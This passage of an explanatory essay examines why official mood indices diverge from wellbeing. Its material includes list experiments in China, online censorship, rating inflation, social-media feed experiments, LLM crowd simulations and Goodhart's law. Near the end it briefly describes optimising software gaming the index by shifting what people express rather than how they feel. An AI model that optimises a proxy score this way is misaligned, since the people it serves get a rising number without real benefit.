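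A list experiment avoids this problem by letting people answer without revealing their own view. To estimate support for a leader, for example, researchers could randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and the other sees the same three plus "I support the leader". Each person reports how many of the statements they agree with, but not which ones.

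People report only how many statements they agree with, so an answer of "two" doesn't reveal which two. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.3, the extra 0.7 must come from the added statement, because random assignment makes the groups alike in other ways. About 70% of people therefore support the leader.

This protection fails for people who agree with all four statements or none of them, so researchers pick harmless statements that hardly anyone would accept all of or reject all of. The method is also imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group, chance can easily move the estimate by about seven points in either direction, compared with less than two for a direct question put to all 2,000.

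In June and November 2020, researchers ran two online surveys in China, each of about 2,000 people, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. They measured support for the government with both direct questions and list experiments. The direct questions suggested overwhelming support, and the list experiments suggested a good deal less.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly, June 2020 | Agreed according to list experiments |
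|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% |

The answers about fear differed even more. When the researchers asked people who would not protest why, only 8% said they feared the consequences. The list experiments suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting.

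Falsification also reversed a comparison between groups. Under direct questioning, ethnic minorities seemed more supportive of Xi than the Han Chinese majority. In the list experiments, support was about 20 points higher among the Han. Minorities face more repression, and apparently gave more positive answers because they had more to fear. An official who ranked regions by expressed support would have put some in the wrong order and overlooked the places with the most discontent.

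Other list experiments in China have found much smaller gaps. One on trust in local and central government found a gap of 5 to 14 percentage points, and *Making the List* cites an earlier experiment that found a gap of only 4. That experiment took place face to face, and interviewers have noticed that respondents sometimes count statements on their fingers, which reveals their answers. Even the larger gaps may be underestimates if people feared that someone was monitoring the online survey. A similar experiment in Russia found that direct questions overstated support for Vladimir Putin by about 7 points, and the average gap across 21 studies of authoritarian regimes is 14 points.

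All of these questions were about politics. People may feel safer admitting to a bad week than to opposing Xi Jinping, so they could falsify their mood much less. But platforms can usually trace the account behind a post, whereas a survey at least promises anonymity. China's 2025 campaign also made pessimism itself a reason for removing posts, which gives people a motive to hide their mood even if they have no political complaint.

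### Code words, irony and silence

Chinese internet users who still want to complain can disguise what they mean with homophones, euphemisms, puns and cultural references, and they keep devising new ones to evade detection (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). For example, "collective walk" is a common euphemism for a protest. A classifier that had never learned this would probably score an invitation to a collective walk as neutral, or even pleasant.

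Coded language stops protecting people once officials understand it. The influencer Hu Chenfeng talked about social class in terms of phones, calling high-quality things "Apple" and inferior ones "Android". He applied the labels to people, cars and universities. According to Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025), a blog run by the Party committee of Zhejiang province accused such vloggers of dividing society and complained that the labels disparaged Chinese phones, which run on Android. Platforms silenced Hu and other influencers in the 2025 campaign, and he had not returned by that December.

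Users also responded with irony, nicknaming the action against Hu, Zhang Xuefeng and the travel vlogger Lan Zhanfei *sanlianfeng*, "the three consecutive censures". They tried to work out for themselves why each man had got into trouble. Such jokes are hard for software to score because they can express a lot of anger in cheerful words.

Some people change the subject. In 2023, Hu filmed a 78-year-old woman who said that her only regular income was a pension of 107 yuan (about $15) a month, and took her to a supermarket to show how little food that bought. Platforms removed the video within hours and censored his accounts. After he resumed posting, he tried similar experiments in other countries. Those videos posed no threat to measured sentiment in China, but nothing suggests that the woman's pension had increased.

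A vlogger known as "Xiao A is online" recorded a life of cheap hostels, internet cafes and one takeaway meal a day, in the spirit of "lying flat", or opting out of the competition for jobs and money. His fans describe him as often looking cheerful in Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online*. Platforms banned him weeks before the campaign began, which would have lowered a count of smiling faces. Officials seem to have objected to the message that someone could be content without a regular job, so what they treat as negative isn't always unhappiness.

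People can also move their discussions to platforms that aren't being measured. After the actor Yu Menglong died in September 2025, many people doubted the official explanation of an accident. Within two weeks the social network Weibo had deleted more than 100,000 posts, cancelled over 1,000 accounts and suspended comments for more than 15,000 others, and Beijing police had arrested three people for spreading rumours. The discussion then moved to overseas platforms. An index built on Weibo would have recorded less anger, although the same people may have been just as angry.

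Simon Luo, a professor of public policy in Singapore, has warned that the 2025 campaign could deepen young people's pessimism, because the campaign does nothing about the economic problems that caused it. No one appears to have tested this prediction. Nobody seems to have counted the users who stopped posting either, and they are the hardest to study because they leave no posts to classify.

### How repression spoils the training data

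Citizens under repression hide their discontent and choose their words strategically, which leaves less useful information in the data used to train the state's AI. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The more repression there is, the worse the AI should perform.

Yang tested this with an AI experiment and a dataset on censorship in China. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI was less accurate at censoring where there was already more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when people reveal what they really think. More data did not easily solve the problem, although the existence of freer countries could help the censors. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s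 cracked up to be* (2023) welcomed the work for testing specific hypotheses, since earlier essays on the subject, including one the post's author co-wrote, had offered only plausible arguments.

Yang studied censorship software, but software that classifies mood probably has the same problem. A platform can train on copies of the posts it deletes, but not on posts that nobody dared to write. In a crisis, people who have kept quiet for years may suddenly complain in ways that don't appear in the training data, so the classifier would be least accurate when officials most needed to know how angry people were.

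Data from abroad is an imperfect substitute for domestic data. The Carnegie Endowment notes that posts on X or Facebook contain plenty of political criticism, but that people inside a censored country discuss politics in a different language and style. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough to fix the problem. Large language models have improved a lot since the 2023 version of the study and may now cope better with puns and slang, but they still can't count complaints that people keep to themselves.

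Coded speech also makes it harder to decide how readily software should flag people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a general dilemma for rulers who rely on prediction: if they set the threshold low, they punish many harmless people and cause a backlash, but if they set it high, they miss real threats. Censors who flag every mention of a walk, for example, will annoy many people who mean an ordinary walk.

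### What citizens and politicians can do to an official index

People in democracies are less afraid, but an official happiness index can still give them reasons to misreport. Frey and Gallus (2013) argue in *Political economy of happiness* that a survey-based index stops being informative once a government adopts it as a goal.

If people answering the survey know that politicians' careers depend on the result, a left-wing voter under a right-wing government has a reason to report being less happy than they are. Suppose 1,000 people rate their lives from 0 to 10. If 300 opponents of the government each take a point off and 200 supporters each add one, the average is 0.1 too low. If the opposition then wins an election, the two groups swap roles and the average becomes 0.1 too high. The index has risen by 0.2 without any change in how people feel about their lives.

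This bias runs in the opposite direction from the one in China. People may exaggerate their unhappiness where they can criticise the government safely, and will hide it where they can't. Comparing the two kinds of country on such an index would therefore overstate how happy the repressive one is relative to the other.

Frey and Gallus don't estimate how many people would answer strategically. One answer among thousands hardly changes an average, so many people may not bother. But millions of people vote even though one vote almost never decides an election.

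Frey and Gallus pay more attention to politicians, who have a stronger incentive and more control. A government that wants a higher index can do useful things, such as reducing unemployment or ending subsidies for long commutes, but it can also manipulate the survey. The left column of the table lists methods Frey and Gallus describe, and the right column gives a possible counterpart for an index built from posts, cameras or feedback buttons.

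| In a happiness survey | In a mood index |
|---|---|
| Ask about wellbeing before asking about politics | Put the camera at the exit instead of beside the queue |
| Hold the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day | Publicise the reading from a holiday week |
| Leave out prisoners, immigrants or the mentally ill | Leave out the platform where people complain most |
| Send reminders only to people who are probably content | Show the feedback buttons only after a successful visit |
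| Discard very low answers as not serious | Filter out furious posts as spam |
| Adopt a new indicator that gives a better result | Replace the classifier |
| Invent happy answers | Post cheerful messages from automated accounts |

Several of these choices can be innocent. Analysts have to remove spam, and a new classifier may be better than the old one. That makes manipulation hard to prove, especially if officials make a dozen small decisions that are each defensible and all raise the score. Frey and Gallus add that happiness data are particularly easy to falsify because they are subjective. False employment figures should eventually conflict with payroll records, but there are no comparable records for checking how people feel.

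There is little research on how often governments manipulate economic data, and the evidence here comes from figures other than happiness. It includes studies of manipulated unemployment statistics and a report in *The Economist* that Argentina's inflation was close to 24% when the official rate was 9.7%. Greece and Italy also understated their budget deficits by large amounts.

A change of method can make comparisons between figures misleading, as a more recent Chinese case shows. Youth unemployment reached a record 21.3% in June 2023. That December, after the statistics bureau revised its method, the rate was 14.9%, according to Global Voices. The revision may have been justified, and some young people may have found jobs in between. But anyone who compared the two figures without knowing about the revision would have thought the job market had improved dramatically.

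Frey and Gallus assume that voters judge a government by a single happiness index, but no large democracy works like that. Where happiness is one published statistic among many, politicians have less to gain from tampering with it.

An independent statistics office can also prevent politicians from using most of the tricks that skew a survey by fixing the questions, dates and sample in advance. But it can't stop respondents from shading their answers. If an index is built from posts, the office would usually have no control over what a platform deleted before the data arrived.

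Rival indices provide another check. Outsiders could dispute Argentina's inflation rate because they had a different estimate to compare it with, and a polling company can likewise run its own happiness survey. A rival mood index is harder to build because it needs posts or images that a platform or a city government controls.

Governments also put pressure on unemployment and inflation figures, yet hardly anyone thinks they should stop publishing them. This is a strong argument against abolishing happiness statistics, but a weaker one against Frey and Gallus, who object to a policy of maximising the index. They want findings about happiness to inform ordinary democratic debate, with parties competing over what to do about them.

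### Ratings that rise faster than satisfaction

Researchers have measured how much scores rise for the wrong reasons in online marketplaces, but not in happiness indices. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote tasks such as programming and data entry, then rate them from one to five stars. Over six years, the share of workers who received a perfect rating grew from 33% to 85%. This could be because the workers got better or because the employers became more generous.

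The researchers compared the public scores with private feedback, which the platform collected from employers for a time and did not show to the worker or future employers. Over that period, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% still gave that worker at least four stars in public.

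The researchers also compared the ratings with employers' written comments. They trained a model on early comments to predict the star rating from the words, then applied it to later ones. If the model predicted a rise of 0.4 stars from the later comments, for instance, but ratings had risen by a full star, the other 0.6 would be inflation. By this method, more than half of the actual increase in ratings over six years was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

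An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed 35–45% or more of the increase to lower standards, so the figure depends on the analysis. Either way, some of the increase was real, because the comments also became more positive. The later estimate may be too low if employers had started to inflate their comments as well as their star ratings.

Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise to employers' reluctance to give bad ratings. An employer may fear an angry complaint, or may not want to harm the worker's chances of finding another job. As more workers receive five stars, a four-star rating goes from mild to serious criticism and does the worker more harm, so fewer employers are willing to give one. That pushes the average higher still.

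A change at the platform provided a test of this explanation. After collecting private feedback for ten months, the platform began showing future employers each worker's average private score. It released the scores in batches, so workers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Scores immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, so they were apparently inflating the scores out of kindness, which anonymity didn't prevent.

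*Reputation Inflation* (2022) found that average ratings had grown more positive in five online marketplaces. Scores on Dubai's Happiness Meter may be inflated too, because a kind customer may not want to get a clerk into trouble by pressing the unhappy face. Without a private measure for comparison, nobody can say how much of the meter's rising score, if any, comes from inflation rather than better service.

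The comparison works less well for social media posts, because someone who complains online about the rent isn't rating a person who might lose work over it. Filippas and colleagues suggest the same is true of people rating products on Amazon, where ratings are more spread out than in marketplaces where people deal with each other directly.

### How large the error could be in a city's index

The marketplace experiment is strong evidence that people change what they express when it starts to have consequences, because the scores moved as soon as the platform changed the consequences. Researchers can only infer the size of the effect in a city's mood index. Estimates of hidden discontent in China alone range from 4 points to nearly 30, and they concern political opinions instead of mood. No one seems to have measured the effect directly, which would require comparing an index with an anonymous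 survey before and after residents learned that officials were using the index.

Comparisons of measured mood over time can become unreliable if the pressure to seem happy changes at the same time as mood does. A steady habit of hiding unhappiness would do these comparisons little harm.

Suppose 60% of a city's residents are content, and half of the other 40% pretend to be. The index reads 80%. The government then punishes people for gloomy posts, which makes the city more frightening to live in. Contentment falls to 50%, but now four-fifths of the discontented pretend, so the index rises to 90% even though fewer people are content. An official who saw only the index would conclude that the punishments had cheered people up, and would have a reason to order more.

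## What changes when a system tries to shift mood?

Changing what people see in a feed can make them a little more or less angry while they read it. It is much less clear whether the feeling lasts. The best-known experiment measured only the words people wrote, and none of the main studies measured life satisfaction.

Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers usually vary. An improvement of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of a population to about the 54th, a change few people would notice in themselves.

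### Facebook's 2014 experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from users' news feeds without telling them, in an experiment covering 689,003 people. The experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), tested for emotional contagion, the spread of feeling from one person to another through what they express.

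Two experiments ran at once. One withheld posts with at least one positive word and the other withheld posts with at least one negative word, both using LIWC's word lists. Each time a user loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a chance of being left out, fixed for that user at between 10% and 90%. Withheld posts stayed on friends' own pages and could appear the next time the feed loaded. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

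The outcome was the percentage of positive and negative words in users' own status updates. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with the control group, with the effect size in brackets.

| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 (0.02 SD) | +0.04 (0.001 SD) |
| Negative | +0.06 (0.008 SD) | −0.07 (0.02 SD) |

Users wrote about 40 words per update, so the largest change amounts to one fewer positive word in every 25 updates. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni compares it, in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, to raising the average height of American men by a twentieth of an inch.

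Kramer and colleagues accept that the effects are small but argue that they matter at Facebook's scale, where even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is a good argument about a mood index, which averages over millions of posts and can register a change that no individual would notice. Withholding negative posts, for example, would have raised an index of positive minus negative words by 0.13 points, but adding up such small changes across many people doesn't make any one person's week better.

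Users also wrote less, which would reduce their weight in an index based on posts. Those shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, and those shown fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer.

### Whether anyone felt different

Nobody asked these users how they felt. Yarkoni imagines logging in to write about a wonderful day at the beach and seeing that an acquaintance's father has just died. Many people would hold back the cheerful post out of tact, without feeling any sadder. Yarkoni thinks this sort of adjustment probably explains much of the effect, which was so small that it wouldn't take many such cases to produce it.

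*Emotions spread like contagious diseases*, a review of research on contagion, makes the same distinction between mimicry, which is copying someone's behaviour, and contagion, which also requires sharing their emotion. The study by Kross and colleagues showed that word counts are poor evidence of shared feeling.

Kramer and colleagues argued that copying alone could not explain their results. People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, which could be copying, but they also used more positive words.

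Galen Panger, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, pointed out a problem with this answer. Removing one kind of post increases the other kind's share of the feed. Of every 1,000 posts, roughly 468 were positive, 224 negative and 308 neutral. If Facebook withheld half the positive ones, 766 posts would remain, and the negative share would rise from 22% to 29%. A user who simply matched the tone of this feed would write fewer positive words and more negative ones, as users did. The arithmetic assumes that few posts contained both kinds of word, and Facebook did not know how many did.

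Some users may still have felt better or worse. The experiment can't distinguish them from users who only changed their wording, although Facebook could have asked users how they felt. Panger notes that researchers could use phone notifications to collect mood reports throughout the day.

### The dispute over consent

The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. HIIG's *All the world's a laboratory* describes the intense debate that followed over whether accepting a website's terms can count as consent to an experiment. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, decided that its rules for protecting research participants did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

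PNAS, which published the paper, normally requires researchers to follow the American federal rules on human subjects, but those rules did not bind Facebook as a private company. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* in July 2014, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, defended the decision to publish but said he was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out.

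Yarkoni defended the experiment, arguing that companies run thousands of similar tests without publishing them, so punishing one that did publish would encourage secrecy. Yarkoni also argued that the risk was no greater than that of using Facebook on an ordinary day. American rules let ethics boards waive consent for some studies with minimal risk, and Yarkoni thought many boards would have done so here. But after the public reaction, Yarkoni admitted having wrongly assumed that most users knew companies experimented on them. That is a large concession, because people can hardly have agreed to something they didn't know was happening.

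The case for the study's importance also conflicts somewhat with the case for its harmlessness. Kramer and colleagues suggested that small effects on emotion could matter for public health at this scale. If so, it is harder to call the risk minimal, at least for the population as a whole. If the effect on feelings was negligible, the experiment was harmless but provides little evidence about how to improve anyone's mood.

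Facebook's experiment lasted a week. A system that learned by trial and error which posts raise a mood index would have to keep experimenting for as long as it ran. A single consent form would be poorly suited to that, and an old user agreement even less so.

### How much anger should count

Facebook has also changed how its ordinary ranking software weighs emotional reactions. Users can respond to a post with an emoji reaction such as "love", "sad" or "angry" instead of a plain like. The Washington Post reported in 2021, from internal documents, that Facebook began giving each emoji reaction five times the weight of a like in 2017 when deciding which posts to show. A post that made many people angry could therefore spread much further than one they liked.

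According to the same report, Facebook cut the weight of an "angry" reaction to that of four likes in 2018 and to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material, while their activity on the site did not fall.

These results concern the posts people saw, so they don't show that anyone felt less angry. The "angry" reaction is also ambiguous, because someone might press it when a post is hateful or when it reports an injustice that more people should know about. Facebook stopped rewarding both kinds of post for angry reactions when it set the weight to zero.

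### What ranking by engagement does to readers

Reactions are one form of engagement, along with replying, reposting and lingering on a post. Platforms rank posts by predicted engagement partly because it is easy to measure, as the researcher Ziv Epstein told Stanford University (2026). This ranking can change people's moods, though platforms don't usually intend it to.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking software would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts those users followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, reporting for each one what emotions its author seemed to express and what they felt themselves.

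The software favoured angrier tweets, and its selection made readers feel angrier. The table compares the ranked tweets with the most recent ones.

| Emotion | Expressed by authors | Felt by readers |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.47 SD | +0.27 SD |
| Sadness | +0.22 SD | +0.09 SD |
| Anxiety | +0.23 SD | +0.12 SD |
| Anger, political tweets only | +0.75 SD | +0.37 SD |

Expressed emotion changed roughly twice as much as felt emotion, so a mood index that scored the posts in people's feeds would have shown the right direction of change but exaggerated the effect on readers.

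Readers also felt 0.12 SD happier with the ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness and less of the other three emotions, reasoning that platforms keep changes that bring users back and that pleasant feelings should bring them back. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions, which an index of positive minus negative feeling would not have shown.

The researchers also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. On average, users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 SD higher than the recent ones, and they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted, at least from political tweets.

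A later study of X's feed suggests how this gap could widen. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* found that the feed amplified posts that conflicted with many users' values, especially Democrats'. The proposed explanation is that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the software counts those replies as interest and shows them more of the same. Nikita Bier has described ragebait on X in a similar way. The study didn't test whether this mechanism causes the amplification, and it compared posts with users' values rather than measuring feelings.

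One possible remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing, from the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated, the ten that the user most wanted to see. Users had reported less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, about these tweets than about the ones Twitter chose. The drawback was that the selection contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. This accounted for almost all of the drop in partisanship, while hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

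A system that raised mood this way would show people fewer posts they disagreed with. They might enjoy that, but it could leave them worse informed about the other side. The feed tested here had only 20 tweets to choose from, so it may have had few civil ones from opponents. Its lasting effects are unknown because nobody used it for even a day.

### Hiding hostile political posts

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that intercepted the feeds of 1,256 American X users while they browsed and reordered the posts in about three seconds. A large language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between parties.

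The experiment ran in July and August 2024, during the US presidential campaign. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants had these posts, about 85 a day on average, pushed far down the page for a week. Others saw about 11 more of them a day. Each group had its own control group.

People rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. Unlike Facebook's experiment, the study therefore measured how people said they felt.

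| Feeling while using the feed | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sad | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |
| Calm or excited | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Seeing fewer hostile posts reduced people's negative feelings but did not detectably increase their positive ones. In the experiment that hid posts, the survey appeared where the first hostile post would have been, so people in the control group often answered it just after reading that post. Some of the 5-point difference is probably due to their immediate reaction to the post, which may have faded by the time they closed the page.

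The follow-up survey, taken after the week ended, found no significant difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. That seems likely, but the follow-up was also a less sensitive measure. It asked people to recall and rate, on a five-point scale, how often they had felt each emotion on social media over the past week, so it could have missed a small lasting effect.

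The changes in attitude did last until the follow-up. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. So a system that adjusted feeds to optimise mood alone could do political harm or good that its mood measure would not detect.

The change had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. About three-quarters said they hadn't noticed the extension making any difference, which makes it less likely that people reported feeling better because they guessed they were supposed to.

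Northwestern University (2026) describes a longer experiment that compared three feeds over two months, one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order and one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. The third reduced people's exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers surveyed participants weekly about online dialogue, partisan animosity and their experience of the platform. Enjoying a platform isn't the same as being in a better mood for the rest of the day, so the study doesn't fill the gap that Piccardi's follow-up left.

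### Using Twitter for half an hour

Reranking changes part of what people see on a platform. Another approach is to compare how people feel when they have and haven't been using the platform.

In *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht (2024) sent 252 American Twitter users five short surveys a day for a week in 2021 and received 6,218 responses. Each survey asked whether the person had used Twitter in the last 30 minutes and how they felt. This method, called experience sampling, relies less on memory than asking people to summarise their week.

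Wellbeing in the study was positive minus negative emotion over the last half hour, so it is a measure of affect. When people had just used Twitter, their wellbeing was 0.10 SD lower than when they hadn't. They also reported 0.19 SD more outrage and 0.22 SD more boredom, but no more anxiety. For comparison, talking to someone in person was associated with 0.15 SD higher wellbeing.

When people used Twitter, they felt slightly worse but also had a slightly stronger sense of belonging (0.11 SD higher). A system that tracked only mood would have counted the half hour as a loss.

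The study can't show that Twitter caused any of this. The researchers controlled for how people had felt at the previous survey, but someone might have opened Twitter because they had become bored or angry in between. People who said they were using it to escape stressful events reported affect 0.25 SD lower, as one would expect if bad moods sometimes came first. People also varied a lot around the average, and many felt better when they had used Twitter.

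People reported tweeting or retweeting in only about 18% of the surveys they answered after using Twitter. An index built from posts would have had no data from them on most of the occasions when their mood dipped.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

An experiment can test whether social media affects mood or mood affects social media use by asking randomly chosen users to leave a platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report two such experiments in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. About 35,000 people took part, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025).

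Some participants deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The control groups deactivated theirs for only the first week, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of staying away for five more weeks. The outcome was an index of self-reported happiness, depression and anxiety.

Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook improved this index by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041. Either effect would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. An exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect, but such subgroup results often fail to replicate.

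This is the best evidence here that an action changed how people felt beyond the moment of reading. But people knew they had left Facebook, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The weeks before a bitter election may also have been an unusually good time to be off the site, in which case the benefit would be smaller in a quiet year.

The experiments don't show which part of the platforms made people feel worse. It could have been political arguments, comparison with other people's lives or lost time. A company that wanted to keep its users and improve their mood would still have to work out what to change.

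### Simulated interventions on Weibo

Officials can't rerun a public scandal to see whether a different response would have calmed people down, so some researchers simulate one. *POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the Chinese social network Weibo in which a large language model generates each user's behaviour. One simulation used the profiles of 1,530 real users who had discussed a public figure's luxury earring in May 2025.

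Each simulated user, or agent, has written beliefs about itself and the event, and six emotions with strengths between 0 and 1. The emotions fade with time and respond to the posts the agent reads. They also move towards those of the agent's neighbours in the network:

new emotion = (1 − ρ) × own emotion + ρ × neighbours' average emotion

Here ρ sets how contagious emotions are. If it were 0.25, and an agent's anger level were 0.2 while its neighbours averaged 0.8, the agent's anger would rise to 0.35. The simulation is therefore built on the assumption that feelings spread between people, which Facebook's experiment was meant to test.

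Shortly after a burst of attention to the earring, the researchers primed 30%, 60% or 100% of the agents for rational analysis, for empathy with the people involved, or for managing their own emotions. They measured the proportion of the agents' emotions that were negative.

| Agents primed | Rational analysis | Empathy | Managing emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| 30% | 0.767 | 0.794 | 0.831 |
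| 60% | 0.753 | 0.806 | 0.644 |
| 100% | 0.571 | 0.878 | 0.572 |

Priming every agent for rational analysis cut the ratio by about a third, while priming them all for empathy raised it slightly. The researchers call the increase the "empathy paradox" and attribute it to empathetic agents absorbing more of one another's distress and passing it on.

The name overstates the result. Empathy priming lowered the ratio at 30% and 60% coverage and backfired only when the researchers primed everyone, which no real campaign could do. Even then, the proportion of anger was 0.569, lower than the 0.600 without priming. The increase in the ratio must have come from other negative emotions, such as sadness, and feeling sad for someone may be better than being furious with them. The rise from 0.844 to 0.878 might also be due to chance, since the results give one figure per condition without a margin of error.

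A bigger difficulty is that the researchers edited the agents' beliefs directly. A government can publish an appeal for calm, but people may ignore or resent it. A second simulation, about a restaurant chain accused of using pre-prepared food, was more realistic because it changed only what the company said. The ratio was 0.792 with the company's actual response, 0.744 if it talked with its customers and 0.831 if it stayed silent. Talking with customers thus lowered the ratio by 0.048, compared with 0.273 for rewriting every agent's outlook in the earring case.

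The researchers checked that the simulated posts resembled real Weibo posts in tone, timing and the way they spread. In the earring case, average sentiment came within 0.03 of the real figure on a scale from −1 to 1. This comparison is a reasonable test of whether the simulation reproduces what people write, but not of whether real users felt what they wrote or would respond to an intervention as the agents did. POSIM doesn't model wellbeing either, since an agent has no job, health or family life that could get better or worse.

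*IntervenSim*, a system by Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2026), also simulates governments and media, which can restrict, correct, publicise or respond to a story. The crowd's reaction then affects what they do next. The researchers judged the system mainly by how well it predicted the number of views a story received, and its outputs cover engagement and attitudes but not wellbeing. An official could use such a tool to find the response that best quietens a controversy without learning whether that response helped anyone.

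### Which actions moved feeling

The table compares the evidence from real people. It leaves out Facebook's reaction weights and the Northwestern experiment, whose reported results don't include a measure of mood.

| Action or behaviour | What researchers measured | Main effect | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding emotional posts on Facebook | Words | At most 0.02 SD | One week |
| Ranking tweets by engagement | Feelings about each tweet | 0.27 SD more anger | The moment of reading |
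| Pushing hostile posts down on X | Feelings in the feed and recalled later | 5 points less anger, then no clear effect | One week, plus a follow-up survey |
| Using Twitter | Feelings in the last half hour | 0.10 SD lower affect, cause unproven | Half an hour at a time, for a week |
| Leaving Facebook or Instagram | Reported emotional state | 0.060 or 0.041 SD better | Six weeks |

In the short term, changing people's feeds clearly changed the feelings they reported. There is good evidence of a longer effect only for leaving a platform altogether, and that effect was small. Withholding emotional posts changed the emotions people expressed, but it is unclear whether it changed how they felt. The longest of these studies tracked people's feelings for only six weeks, too short to show whether people get used to a calmer feed or whether small improvements add up.

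An index built from posts would be misleading about which action worked best. Withholding negative posts would raise the index, although nobody knows whether users felt better. People who feel better after leaving Facebook no longer post there, so the index can't record their improvement.

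## Why does a mood index come apart from wellbeing when a system optimises it?

A system that optimises a mood index tends to use whatever method raises the index most easily. People benefit if that method makes them feel better. But if it changes what they express instead, the index rises by more than their wellbeing does, and their wellbeing can fall if the extra expression is a strain. Software that learns by trial and error can find such methods without anyone pointing them out.

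A mood index that stops tracking wellbeing once a system optimises it is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone tries to use them for control, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. In the regressional form, choosing whatever scores highest also selects for errors in the score. In the extremal form, the score moves into a range where its old link with the goal no longer holds. In the causal form, someone raises the score in a way that does not advance the goal. In the adversarial form, other people exploit the score for their own purposes. The four often occur together, and for a mood index the damage probably increases roughly in the order listed.

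### Picking the best-scoring action

Suppose a city tries many small changes, such as street concerts, shorter forms and longer library hours, and records how far the mood index moves after each one. The recorded change M is the real change in wellbeing W plus an error E, which comes from things like the weather or a football result:

M = W + E

Assume that W and E are independent and normally distributed around zero. Then, among actions that score m,

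average W = m × var(W) ÷ (var(W) + var(E))

where var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread. If the two variances are equal, an action that scores 2 delivers 1 on average. Real gains and lucky errors are then equally likely to produce a high score, so each accounts for half of it.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it does little harm by itself. An action that scores 2 is still a better bet than one that scores 1, which delivers only 0.5. The city gets less than it hoped for but still chooses well. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the adjustment. Here, the city only has to multiply each score by the fraction in the formula before using it.

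A system that skips the correction can choose the worse action when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose var(W) is 1 for every action, and var(E) is 1 for changes to forms but 9 for outdoor events, which depend on the weather. An event that scores 3 then raises wellbeing by 0.3 on average, while a new form that scores 2 raises it by 1. The system will pick the event if it compares raw scores.

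The fraction in the formula is also the square of the correlation between the index and wellbeing, so a correlation of 0.5 would mean that a quarter of any measured gain is real. The correlations in the validation studies can't be used directly, because they describe how scores and survey answers vary between counties, countries or days. The formula depends on how they vary between the actions a city might take, which nobody seems to have measured.

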